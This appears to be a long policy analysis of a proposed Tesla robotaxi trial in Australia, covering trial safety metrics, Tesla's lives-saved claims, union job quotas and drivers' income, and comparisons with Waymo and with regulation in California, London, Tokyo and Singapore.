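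Melbourne would be a hard place to start. At many junctions in the city centre, a driver turning right has to pull over to the far left, wait for the lights to change and then cross in front of the waiting traffic. This "hook turn" keeps cars off the tram tracks. Before the launch, Tesla released a clip of a Model 3 completing one with a person in the driver's seat, according to The New Daily's *‘Game-changer’: Tesla drops major Australian hint*. The car made the turn well, but Tesla chose which clip to release. One sceptical Tesla fan thought stopping for people getting off trams would be harder, and a mistake there would certainly be more dangerous.

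School zones are another local problem, because in much of Australia the lower limit applies only at certain hours on school days. Besides reading the sign, a car has to check the time and whether it is the school holidays.

Kangaroos are most active around dawn and dusk, when cameras have less light, and they can change direction suddenly. A system that estimates distance from where an object touches the road may overestimate the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop. Volvo had this problem when it tested animal detection in Australia. Tesla has not said how its unsupervised software handles kangaroos.

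A city trial would hardly test any of this, or how the cars handle the country roads where driving is most dangerous. The Northern Territory's road death rate per person is more than double that of the rest of Australia, according to Charting Transport, and about 44% of its road deaths happen on roads with limits of 110 or 130 km/h. Good results in Brisbane would be very little evidence of safety on a highway outside Katherine. They also wouldn't support Tesla's claim that automated vehicles would save hundreds of lives nationally.

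City streets are dangerous enough for a first trial, though. In Australia in 2025, pedestrian deaths rose 13%, cyclist deaths rose 32%, and deaths on roads with a 50 km/h limit rose by almost a fifth (Megaproject, 2026). A robotaxi would spend much of its time on those roads, so a trial should record how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, even when nothing goes wrong.

### A trial that would teach something

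Australia's trial guidelines already require companies to report crashes, near misses and emergency takeovers. To learn whether the software is safe, a state would also need to know how far the cars drove and in what conditions, and to decide beforehand which results would end the trial.

| What to record | When to pause or stop |
|---|---|
| Distance by road type, speed, weather and time of day | Pause if the records are incomplete |
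| Crashes, by severity and with the cause | Pause after any death or serious injury; stop if crashes pass an agreed number |
| Takeovers by the safety driver, and what would have happened otherwise | Keep the driver until the car has gone an agreed distance without needing one |
| Red lights, wrong-way driving and speeding in school zones | Pause at the first red light or wrong-way incident |
| Remote help, with advice and driving counted separately | End remote driving if it causes a crash |
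| Cars that block a tram, a bus or an ambulance | Pause if it happens again after a fix |

The takeovers matter most in the first stage, when a safety driver is aboard. Engineers can replay each one in a simulator to see whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over. Tesla shouldn't be the only one to judge whether a takeover was necessary, since calling one unnecessary makes its software look better.

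A state could use one crash every 320,000 kilometres, the lower of the two American figures, as its human benchmark. By the same arithmetic as for deaths, the software would have to drive about 960,000 kilometres without a crash, or a takeover that prevented one, to show with 95% confidence that it was better than the benchmark. Twenty cars could drive that far in 240 days. If there were one crash or such takeover, the requirement would rise to about 1.5 million kilometres, which would take just over a year. Tesla could meet this demanding standard within a normal trial if the software is as good as the company says.

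Once the driver was gone, the state could stop the trial at the seventh crash of the same kind within 960,000 kilometres. Cars that matched the human benchmark for safety would average three crashes over that distance and reach seven only about 3% of the time. Cars that crashed three times as often would reach seven about 79% of the time, but those that crashed twice as often would do so only 39% of the time. A larger trial would detect that smaller increase more often but expose more people to the risk.

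The benchmark should be Australian. A state could put the same recording equipment in ordinary taxis and hire cars on the same streets and count their crashes and near misses in the same way. This would cost money, but without it Tesla and its critics would argue over benchmarks as they do in the United States.

Tesla's frequent software updates could undermine all of this, because 20 cars would drive at most about 84,000 kilometres in the two or three weeks between updates, far too little to judge one version. The state could ask Tesla to freeze the software for several months except for urgent safety fixes, or restart the count after any update that substantially changed how the car drives. The results Tesla must publish should include the distance driven and the full description of each crash, given how much it has withheld in the United States.

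Tesla could run the first stage with Model Ys or with its Cybercab prototypes that have steering wheels. The prototypes would be better preparation for a later Cybercab trial, because results from a Model Y might not carry over to a smaller, lighter car with cameras in different places.

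## What would Australia gain, and who could lose work?

Driverless cars could eventually save many Australian lives and make travel easier for people who can't drive, but both benefits would be small in the first two years. Taxi and rideshare drivers could lose income much sooner. Tesla's submission estimates large gains from an earlier national law, while the Transport Workers' Union wants a limit on how much work the cars may take.

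### Tesla's claim

Tesla told the Senate inquiry that bringing the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL) forward from 2029 to 2027 would save hundreds of lives, prevent thousands of injuries and produce more than A$10 billion in benefits, Information Age reported. Tesla attributed the figures to independent modelling by the Autonomous Vehicle Association of Australia and said the government had already seen it.

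The association does not appear to have published the model. It is also unclear who wrote it and who the association's members and funders are. If Tesla were a member, it would be hard to call the model "independent". The result must depend heavily on how quickly Australians would take up automated vehicles and how many deaths those vehicles would prevent, and neither assumption is public. The senators could ask Tesla for both.

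Uptake is especially hard to predict. The government's transport researchers at BITRE test how much their forecasts change when they vary the date automated vehicles are introduced, the speed of uptake and the eventual market share. Industry forecasts have been less careful. Government News reported an earlier forecast, made for the Australian Driverless Vehicle Initiative, of A$95 billion a year in gains and 16,000 new jobs. That forecast also included a warning of rapid, uncontrolled adoption from 2020, which didn't happen.

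### How many lives in two years?

A simple formula gives a rough test of Tesla's claim:

Lives saved = yearly road deaths × share of driving automated × cut in deaths per kilometre × years

Suppose 1,300 people die on Australian roads each year, and automated cars cause 80% fewer deaths per kilometre than human drivers. If automated cars did all the driving, they would save 2,080 lives in two years (1,300 × 0.8 × 2). To save 200, about the minimum for "hundreds", they would have to do an average of 9.6% of all driving over that period. If their share grew steadily from zero, it would have to reach about 19% of driving by the end.

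The table assumes that Australians drive 265 billion kilometres a year, as in the earlier illustration of death rates, and that a robotaxi covers 200 kilometres a day.

| Share of driving automated | Lives saved in two years | Robotaxis needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | About 0.6 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 21 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 208 | 363,000 |
| 50% | 1,040 | 1.8 million |

In Australia, a fleet as large as Tesla's American one might save one life every two or three years.

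Private cars could help, but it would take about two million of them, each driven 12,500 kilometres a year, to do 9.6% of the driving. Tesla could in principle make its existing cars driverless with a software update, if a regulator approved it. But even if all 160 million kilometres that Tesla's customers have driven with the supervised software were in Australia rather than New Zealand, they would be less than 0.1% of Australian driving over the same period.

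The assumed 80% cut is also generous. Waymo reports a similar cut in injury crashes, but nobody has shown one in deaths, and Tesla hasn't shown one in either injury crashes or deaths. With a 40% cut, automated cars would have to do 19% of all driving to save 200 lives. The formula also treats every kilometre as equally dangerous. Robotaxis would start in cities, where driving is generally safer than on country highways, though a robotaxi that took home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk at 2am would do more good than average.

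If conditional deployment starts in 2027 as planned, some automated driving will happen in those two years even without the AVSL, so Tesla can't count the lives those cars would save anyway as a benefit of bringing the law in earlier.

### Counting the later years

Tesla could reasonably reply to this calculation that an earlier law might bring forward adoption in all later years, so that Australia would reach in 2045 the level it would otherwise have reached in 2047. Most of the lives saved would then come long after 2029.

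The same formula works with automated cars' share of driving at the end of the period in place of their share in 2027 and 2028. If every year's savings arrive two years early, the country gains two extra years at that final level of use and gives up only the first two years, when hardly anyone was using the cars. If automated cars did half of all driving by the end, the two-year head start would save about 1,040 lives.

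The best Australian estimate of the benefits is in *The Economic Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2021 study for the federal transport department by the economics consultancy The CIE and the engineering firm WSP. According to a summary by the US Department of Transportation, the study estimated that these vehicles would save more than 8,000 lives and A$152 billion in crash costs between 2020 and 2070. Tanenblatt and colleagues note that only about A$15 billion of those savings would come by 2050.

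The other A$137 billion comes in the last 20 years, an average of almost A$7 billion a year. If the whole rollout happened two years earlier, it would therefore save roughly another A$14 billion in crash costs by 2070, and about 700 lives at the study's ratio of lives to dollars. Tesla's numbers are in that range. But its claim would look much too high if the count stopped at 2050, because the study's estimate of total savings from the technology by then, not just from a two-year head start, is equivalent to only about 800 lives.

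It isn't known whether the association's model counts the benefits this way. Tesla's sentence could easily lead a senator to think that Australia would save hundreds of lives by 2029, which is very unlikely. A gain of hundreds over several decades is plausible, but it assumes that a late start would leave Australia two years behind permanently. The country might catch up by buying cheaper and better cars once the law was ready. If the gap had shrunk to six months by the end of the period, the gain would be a quarter as large.

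Other industry estimates have a similar weakness. *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York* (Goldin, 2024) reports a finding by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that automated vehicles could have saved up to 1,300 lives in California from 2020 to 2022 if the state had allowed their full deployment. But no company had nearly enough vehicles in those years, whatever the law allowed. Britain's car industry body allowed more time, forecasting 3,200 lives saved by 2040 (Moran, 2024, *Automated Vehicles Bill will unlock multi-billion UK self-driving revolution*).

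Zipper (2026) disagrees with boosters who imply that regulations are in effect killing people by delaying self-driving cars. The boosters' argument depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, and a trial is one way to find out whether Tesla's are.

### What the union wants

Even a large national gain could leave some people worse off. The Australian Department of Infrastructure cautions that how people respond to automated vehicles can change how large the benefits are and who receives them.

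The Transport Workers' Union wants the government to ensure that human drivers are assigned 95% of transport jobs in the early rollout and at least 85% later. It made the proposal to a separate parliamentary inquiry into artificial intelligence. The union also wants governments to consult workers before the vehicles arrive, keep humans in control and accountable, and put productivity gains into wages, conditions and new jobs for displaced workers. Companies would have to show that a deployment brought real social and economic benefits.

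The Australian Services Union shares some of these concerns. It asked the same inquiry for a "worker-first" approach and more openness about the changes employers expect AI to bring, according to McNamara (2026), *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*. The transport union had already warned in 2018 of widespread job losses and wage polarisation if governments kept refusing to consult and regulate, according to iTnews' *Transport union demands AI speed bump*.

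### How a quota could work

The quoted proposal doesn't define "transport job", which could mean a person's employment or a single booking, which is what taxi drivers usually mean by a job. It also doesn't specify whether the quota would apply to each company or to the whole market, which matters a great deal to Tesla.

Suppose people in a city take 100,000 taxi and rideshare trips a day. A market-wide quota would let robotaxis provide 5,000 of those trips at first and 15,000 later. If each car made 20 trips a day, the quota would allow 250 robotaxis at first and 750 later, which the state would have to divide among Tesla, Waymo and any other operators. A 20-car trial would be well below the initial limit.

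If the quota applied to each company, Tesla would need 19 trips with human drivers for every robotaxi trip. To run 20 robotaxis, it would need about 380 cars with human drivers. Unlike Uber, Tesla has no ride-hailing business with human drivers in Australia. HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* reports that Uber has pushed state and city lawmakers in the United States to require robotaxi operators to run "hybrid networks" that also use human drivers, and attributes this to Uber's rivalry with Waymo. An Australian quota for each company would similarly protect Uber from Tesla, whether or not it helped drivers.

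A market-wide quota would protect drivers. If the total number of trips stayed the same, drivers could lose at most 15% of their trips. If cheaper or quicker rides increased the total by 18%, they would have as many trips as before. But a quota that counted trips would let robotaxis take the long, profitable airport runs and leave drivers the short ones, so the state might do better to count fares.

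Much of the burden would fall on passengers, who would pay higher fares or wait longer once robotaxis reached the quota's limit. The quota would probably cause few extra deaths, because taxis and rideshare cars account for only a small part of the country's driving. But if "transport jobs" includes driving trucks and buses, the quota would affect far more of the economy. It would also keep people in some jobs after machines could do them more cheaply and safely. That is easier to defend as a way to give drivers time to adjust than as a permanent rule.

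### Drivers' earnings

A reliable count of Australia's taxi and rideshare drivers is hard to find, partly because many work part-time or use several apps. As an indication of scale in one large city, London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). Many Australian drivers are migrants, and some may struggle to find other work that fits around study or family.

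Rideshare drivers could lose income well before any job losses show up in statistics, because they are mostly paid by the trip and cover their own costs. For example, a driver who earns A$1,500 a week in fares and spends A$600 on car payments, insurance and other fixed costs has A$900 left. If robotaxis took a tenth of the driver's fares, that would fall to A$750, a drop of 17%.

American evidence on this is still thin. Drivers in Atlanta have reported lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits between rides since Waymo's rollout began in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The reports came through a drivers' union that is campaigning for limits on robotaxis. They may well be accurate, but more drivers or a change in what the apps pay could have had the same effects. To separate these causes, researchers would need trip and pay records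 from before and after the rollout, and ideally the same records from a similar city without robotaxis.

Australia could start collecting such records now. A state that waited until a Tesla trial had become a service would have no earlier records for comparison. In Singapore, MPs from the labour movement have asked the government to monitor drivers' earnings more closely and give them more help with the transition, according to NTUC's *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore* (2026).

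The Atlanta union wants a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport and a fee of US$0.50 to US$1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for grants and job training. A fee interferes less with the service than a quota, but it would raise very little at first. At A$1 a ride, 20 robotaxis each making 20 trips a day would bring in A$146,000 a year, while 1,000 would bring in A$7.3 million. The money would also have to reach the drivers who lose work. When rideshare disrupted the taxi industry, New South Wales and Victoria charged levies of about A$1 a trip to fund assistance, but much of it went to taxi licence holders, who did not always drive the taxis themselves.

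#### The new jobs

Robotaxis create some work too. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company will still need technicians and operators for tasks such as changing tyres and calibrating sensors (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). Fleets also need people to clean, charge and remotely assist the cars.

These jobs are unlikely to replace driving jobs one for one. A taxi on the road day and night might need two or three drivers, and a robotaxi that needed as many staff would save its owner little in wages. More trips at lower fares could make up part of the difference. The new jobs might also suit different people or be in other places. Tesla's remote operators work in the United States. A state could ask Tesla to base these jobs in Australia and offer local drivers training for them first.

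### People who cannot drive

A robotaxi could be very useful to someone who can't drive because of blindness, epilepsy or age, if it were cheaper than a taxi or easier to get. In a survey of more than 5,000 Australian adults, 82% thought driverless vehicles would improve mobility for people with driving impairments, according to MHD Supply Chain's *Majority of Australians want self-driving cars* (2016). A federal parliamentary committee also drew attention to people who are elderly, have disabilities or live outside the cities, as Technology Decisions' *Committee's verdict on driverless cars* reported.

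Tesla's current cars would help only some passengers. The Cybercab can't take someone who has to stay in their wheelchair, and it has no driver to carry bags or walk a frail passenger to the door. If robotaxis took the easy trips and taxi services with drivers shrank, people who depend on that help might find it harder to get a ride.

People in rural areas would probably wait longest for robotaxis. A robotaxi has to stay busy to earn back its cost, so companies start in places with many passengers, which usually have buses and taxis already. A government that wanted robotaxis in a small town might have to subsidise them, as it does buses. According to Tanenblatt and colleagues, the national action plan includes work on coordinating apps that combine different kinds of transport, particularly for people who can't drive.

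### Traffic and public transport

Robotaxis could easily make traffic worse, because they drive empty between passengers. If 30% of a robotaxi's distance is empty, a 10-kilometre ride involves about 14 kilometres of driving. If robotaxis replaced a tenth of private car travel at that rate, total traffic would rise by about 4%. Replacing ordinary taxis would affect traffic less, since they also drive around empty, but a passenger who would otherwise catch a bus adds the whole 14 kilometres.

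Automated cars may use road space more efficiently, but the benefit would be small at first. The Economic Society of Australia's *Connected and automated vehicles CBA* estimates that they would raise urban road capacity by only 2% when they make up a tenth of the traffic, and by 24% when they make up all of it. Early versions could even reduce capacity. In the same modelling, a basic automated car takes up as much motorway space as 1.2 ordinary cars, and an intermediate one takes up as much space on an urban street as 1.32 ordinary cars.

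Passengers' behaviour could add to congestion. The University of Sydney's *Autonomous vehicles and implications for future transport system* (2017) points out that people who can work or watch a film in the car may mind traffic jams less, and that some may switch from public transport. The CIE's study counts the freed time as a benefit, which it is for the passenger, but the extra cars would slow everyone else down.

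The most recent Australian research, *Environmental Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (Davies, Li and colleagues, 2025), found both good and bad effects. The study, done at RMIT University in Melbourne with the federal transport department's involvement, examined policy scenarios. Automated vehicles could cut energy use by around 15%, according to a summary in Fifth Quadrant's *Is Australia ready for a robotaxi revolution?*, but could also increase total driving and draw people away from public transport. AAP's *Bumpy path predicted for self-driving cars in Australia* adds that cities might need fewer car parks but could sprawl further. The findings favour shared vehicles over private ones, according to iMOVE's *CAVs and the environment*, so a robotaxi fleet may be a better way to introduce the technology than selling Cybercabs to households.

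A state could set permit conditions, such as limiting empty driving at peak hour or requiring Tesla to report it. It could also encourage robotaxi trips to public transport stations. In Los Angeles, Waymo has offered US$3 credits for rides to or from certain rail and bus stops, and in Chandler, Arizona, its cars have joined the city's on-demand public transport, according to a presentation by Chamber of Progress (2025). Neither example shows how many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus the whole way.

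### What Australians think

Australians are divided about driverless cars, and survey results depend a good deal on the question asked. Pettendy reports in *Almost half of Australians are opposed to self-driving cars* that 44% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the insurance comparison company iSelect opposed fully driverless cars in their area, and more than a quarter thought the technology could increase accidents. According to iSelect's *Self-Driving Trust Index*, the Australian sample was 500 people who drive or travel by car, so the 44% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

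In a survey of 562 people, nearly half saw automated vehicles as desirable, while a third or more were typically undecided, according to The Conversation's *Australians are open to self-driving vehicles*.

Two commercial surveys, published without clear sample sizes, suggest less enthusiasm. The market research firm Fifth Quadrant found that 30% of Australians would be comfortable in a fully autonomous vehicle and 35% would be willing to use a robotaxi, with younger people much keener. The finance website Savvy found that 63% had concerns about autonomous driving and only 17% were mostly or entirely comfortable with it. Paint & Panel's *Savvy Autonomous Driving Survey* reports that concern had risen over three years.

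Probably few people in these surveys have ridden in a robotaxi, so their views could change in either direction if robotaxis arrived. RACV, Victoria's main motoring club, welcomes robotaxis in Australia "under trial conditions", which is close to what Tesla requested. The public may be less willing to accept the Cybercab than the Model Y. Three-quarters of the 562 people in the academic survey wanted automated vehicles to keep the option of a human driver, which the production Cybercab doesn't have.

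## How do Waymo's plans and trials abroad compare?

Waymo has driven much further than Tesla with nobody at the wheel, but it appears no closer to carrying passengers in Australia. Waymo wanted to start trials there in 2026 and approached the federal government a year before Tesla wrote to the Senate, but no trial is known to have begun. The move from supervised to driverless rides has also been slow in other countries. In London, where paid rides in self-driving cars started in September, every car still had a licensed driver in November.

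### Waymo's approach to Canberra

Waymo's head of international policy, George Ivanov, first spoke to Mike Makin, a senior official in the federal transport department, in 2023. He contacted Makin again in 2025 and promoted Waymo's tests in Tokyo, which used right-hand-drive Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs, according to Information Age. In September, Makin told Ivanov he had spoken to the team that handles vehicle import approvals. Ivanov wrote to the transport minister, Catherine King, in October to request a "confidential briefing" on Waymo's "2026 plans in Australia".

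The exchange became public in early 2026, after the technology newsletter The Sizzle obtained the emails through a freedom of information request. The Department of Infrastructure blacked out many passages, but the emails show that King's office turned down the meeting on 28 October. Three weeks later, her deputy chief of staff offered to meet Waymo instead. The Sizzle reports that Waymo briefed the minister's office, although the readable emails show only the offer.

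Waymo had an hour-long video meeting scheduled for 5 November with officials from the federal government and one state, whose name the department blacked out. The state sent people responsible for road safety, legal advice, strategy and relations with other governments. The agenda, prepared by Waymo's registered lobbying firm, GRACosway, gave each government ten minutes to describe the current situation, so Waymo was there partly to learn the rules.

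The unnamed state may have been New South Wales. The Sizzle had reported in 2025 that Transport for NSW was in very early talks with Waymo. Information Age, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that Waymo had begun looking for an office in Sydney.

Waymo also made an economic case. The released papers include a brochure with modelling by AECOM, an engineering consultancy, of the San Francisco Bay Area's economy in 2035. AECOM estimated that annual output would be about US$102 billion higher if about 5% of the area's jobs shifted to work related to automated vehicles. That estimate is of little use for predicting the effects in Sydney, because Waymo has its headquarters and many of its engineers in the Bay Area, while Australia would mostly be importing the technology.

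When the emails came out, Waymo told The Sizzle that it had no "specific plans or a timeline to share" for Australia. *‘Like Victorian drivers’* (Mulcrone, 2026), a November item for the Perth radio station 6PR, still described the country as a key expansion market for the company. But with less than four weeks left in 2026, Waymo is not known to have received an import approval or a trial permit. Its early contact with Canberra did not produce a trial within a year. It isn't clear whether Australian regulators delayed the company or whether it put other cities first.

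### Waymo and Tesla as applicants

If both companies applied to the same state for a permit, Waymo would have stronger safety evidence, but Tesla would find it easier to start.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 204 million km by September 2025 | About 3 million km by September 2026 |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar, with detailed maps | Cameras |
| Driving on the left | Tests in Tokyo and London | 160 million km in Australia and New Zealand, all supervised |
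| Controls for a safety driver | Yes | Yes in the Model Y, but not in the production Cybercab |
| Cars in Australia | None known | Model Ys on sale and Cybercabs on display |
| Local presence | A lobbying firm, and reportedly a search for an office | An established car business |

Waymo would have to import its cars, which explains why it asked about import approvals so early. But the cars might be fairly easy to approve, because they have ordinary controls and Jaguar used to sell the I-PACE in Australia, so the department would already know the basic vehicle. It would still have to consider the sensors and computers that Waymo adds.

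Waymo will soon have another right-hand-drive car. In October Waymo (2026) announced that Toyota would build a driverless version of its electric bZ4X SUV in Japan, with Waymo's equipment installed in the same plant. The companies will start testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and plan to send them to Britain and Waymo's other markets later. They didn't mention Australia, but Toyota already sells the ordinary bZ4X there. A state worried about crash protection could accept this car more readily than a Cybercab.

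Tesla's experience of driving on the left comes from its customers, while Waymo's comes from professional drivers. Waymo would also have to map an Australian city before it could offer rides there.

A state could approve trials by both companies. If they followed the same reporting rules and drove on similar streets, the state would learn more than it could from either trial alone, because it could compare Tesla's local crash rate with Waymo's as well as with human drivers'.

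### California's freeway restriction

Despite Waymo's long record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last month barred its driverless cars from freeways (motorways), effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a DMV spokesman said driverless freeway trips posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working.

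The DMV pointed to two incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on another freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said that on Route 101 its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, and it called the incidents "largely isolated".

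Waymo had already stopped its freeway trips in May after similar problems, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It made changes and resumed the trips, but the problem came back.

The California DMV's freeway order applies only to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, and its service on city streets continues. The company has also chosen to stop driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To lift the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not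 set a date, and is not known to have lifted the restriction since.

Australian motoring journalist James Ward told 6PR that autonomous vehicles fail to account for roadworks. That is too sweeping, since Waymo's cars pass many roadworks without trouble, but a fault that keeps putting cars among road workers is serious even if it is rare. A state could reduce the risk by requiring separate permission for motorways and by first testing the cars at mock roadworks on a closed track. If a company said it had fixed a fault, the state could repeat the test to check.

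California acted within six days of the Route 101 incident, and it restricted only the part of the service that worried it. Tesla asked for this kind of partial suspension in its comments on Australia's planned law. But the order became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. An Australian state should tell the public at once if it restricts a trial.

None of this suggests that Tesla is safer on motorways. According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo was the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in California, and it had driven 61.5 million miles (99 million kilometres) in the state since 2023. Tesla's ride service there has a human supervisor in every car, who might correct a mistake at a construction zone before it becomes an incident.

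### How other places opened their roads

#### California

California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a driverless service. Under rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, a company testing cars rather than heavy vehicles must drive 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) in each stage, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A trial of 20 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would reach that distance in 20 days. The same cars would need to drive 960,000 kilometres, 12 times as far, to show convincingly that they beat a human benchmark, so California's distance is better understood as a minimum amount of practice.

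The Assembly paper counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, but only six that have received a permit to test without one. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, reached the last stage and then lost its permits.

Even Waymo, which received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018, didn't win approval to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour until August 2023, almost five years later. A company starting today should be faster, because the technology was much less mature when Waymo began.

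#### London

Britain lets companies test automated vehicles on public roads without a special permit. A non-binding code of practice covers the tests, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from a transport department official (Connick, 2026). Companies must follow ordinary traffic and insurance law and always have a licensed person ready to take control. Waymo has been testing in London this year with a driver and no passengers, and had 24 cars there at one point, according to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor.

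Carrying passengers without a driver requires a permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026. The national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides whether to issue a permit, but permits for London also need the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority.

The first paid service avoided this process by using cars that TfL had licensed as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs. Uber and Wayve, the British self-driving company, began offering rides in them on 3 September. Under that licence, a driver has to sit behind the wheel and remains legally responsible for the trip, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). No company had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit in London when the service began.

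The service is tiny. TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (2026) reports that it started with 12, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Uber had enough drivers that it could add a few experimental cars without depending on those cars.

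Britain is behind schedule. In June 2025 its government promised small services without safety drivers by spring 2026, ahead of a wider rollout in 2027. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by failing to publish guidelines companies needed. Kersley found that the causes were more complicated and included infighting at TfL and the limits of the technology.

By October, TfL had still not said when it would publish its guidance, according to the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The Assembly's transport committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets. It also objected that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, and that a service without drivers would have nobody to help older or disabled passengers. On 1 November the London rides still had licensed drivers,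 according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

#### Tokyo and Singapore

Japan has allowed level 4 services since April 2023, when changes to its Road Traffic Act took effect. An operator needs permission from the public safety commission of the prefecture where it wants to run. Waymo began in Tokyo in April 2025, when drivers from a local taxi company drove its Jaguars manually to collect data on the streets. The Toyota cars will go through a separate testing stage in 2027. Waymo evidently expects to repeat some of the work when it changes vehicles, which matters for Tesla if it starts with a Model Y and later wants to use the Cybercab.

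Singapore is a good guide to how far ahead Waymo plans. Reuters' *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Singapore in 2028* (2026) reported that on 18 September 2026 the company announced a service there by 2028, its first in Southeast Asia. Waymo is working with the transport ministry and the Land Transport Authority, according to AsiaOne's *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (2026). Even with the government as a partner, it has allowed itself between 15 months and a little over two years to launch.

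Waymo also plans to launch in Germany and says it is coming to Toronto. In Germany it intended to begin by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It would probably do the same in Sydney.

| | California | London | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a driverless service | State permits, after two stages of testing | National permit with TfL's consent | Permission from the public safety commission |
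| First steps | Tests with a safety driver, then without | Tests with a driver, then paid rides with a driver | Manual driving to collect data, then testing |
| Time taken | Almost five years from Waymo's first driverless permit to paid rides across San Francisco | Two years from the Act to the first chance to apply | Waymo began in April 2025 |
| Latest position | Waymo carries passengers, but not on freeways | Paid rides with a driver | Toyota cars due to start testing in 2027 |

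### Has Tesla tested without a driver abroad?

It is unclear whether any country outside the United States has allowed Tesla to test driverless cars on public roads. Its known driverless services are all in Texas and Florida, and the Cybercabs it sent to New Zealand were bound for a private proving ground.

A state could ask Tesla to list every permission it has held or been refused, which would show whether another country where people drive on the left has already supervised a driverless Tesla. Australia's trial guidelines let a state take account of results from abroad. If there is such a country, Australian officials could ask their counterparts there what went wrong and which conditions they wished they had set. If there isn't, the state would have to find out for itself and should start with a smaller trial. Waymo can at least refer officials to its tests in Britain and Japan, where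 people also drive on the left.

### An Australian start in 2027

London's example suggests that a small paid service with safety drivers is achievable in Australia in 2027. The first rides in London came less than a month after news of TfL's approval, though Wayve had been preparing for much longer. An Australian state could do the same by combining a trial permit with its ordinary passenger transport rules. Tesla could use Model Ys, and the state could watch how the cars dealt with real passengers while a safety driver was there to correct them. The service would also stay far below the union's proposed limit on driverless work. London's 12 cars all had safety drivers, and their number equalled about 0.03% of the app's other drivers.

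A driverless service is much less likely to follow within the year. Britain missed its target even though it had a national law and a government that wanted quick results. If Australia passed the AVSL in 2027 and took as long as Britain to open applications, companies could not apply until 2029. A company with a trial permit would avoid that wait, but it would still have to complete the supervised stage first.

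London also had trouble because one body could block the permit and hadn't told companies what it wanted. The same could easily happen in Australia, where federal, state and sometimes council officials all have a say. A state that wants driverless cars in 2027 should publish its criteria early that year, with the agreement of everyone who could block a permit.

Waymo is unlikely to beat Tesla to a paid service in Australia unless it has done more preparation than is publicly known. If it announced a Sydney launch in January 2027 and followed the same timetable as in Singapore, the first rides would come between about April 2028 and April 2029. Even so, Waymo could be mapping streets and testing with specialists in 2027, and Tesla might be doing no more than that.

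Uber already has customers and drivers in Australia, so it could be a third contender if a partner supplied the vehicles, but it is not known to have applied for a trial. Its London service with Wayve would be easy to copy in an Australian city, because Uber could send a human driver to any trip that the automated cars couldn't handle, while Tesla's passengers would have to wait for another robotaxi or book a ride with Uber.
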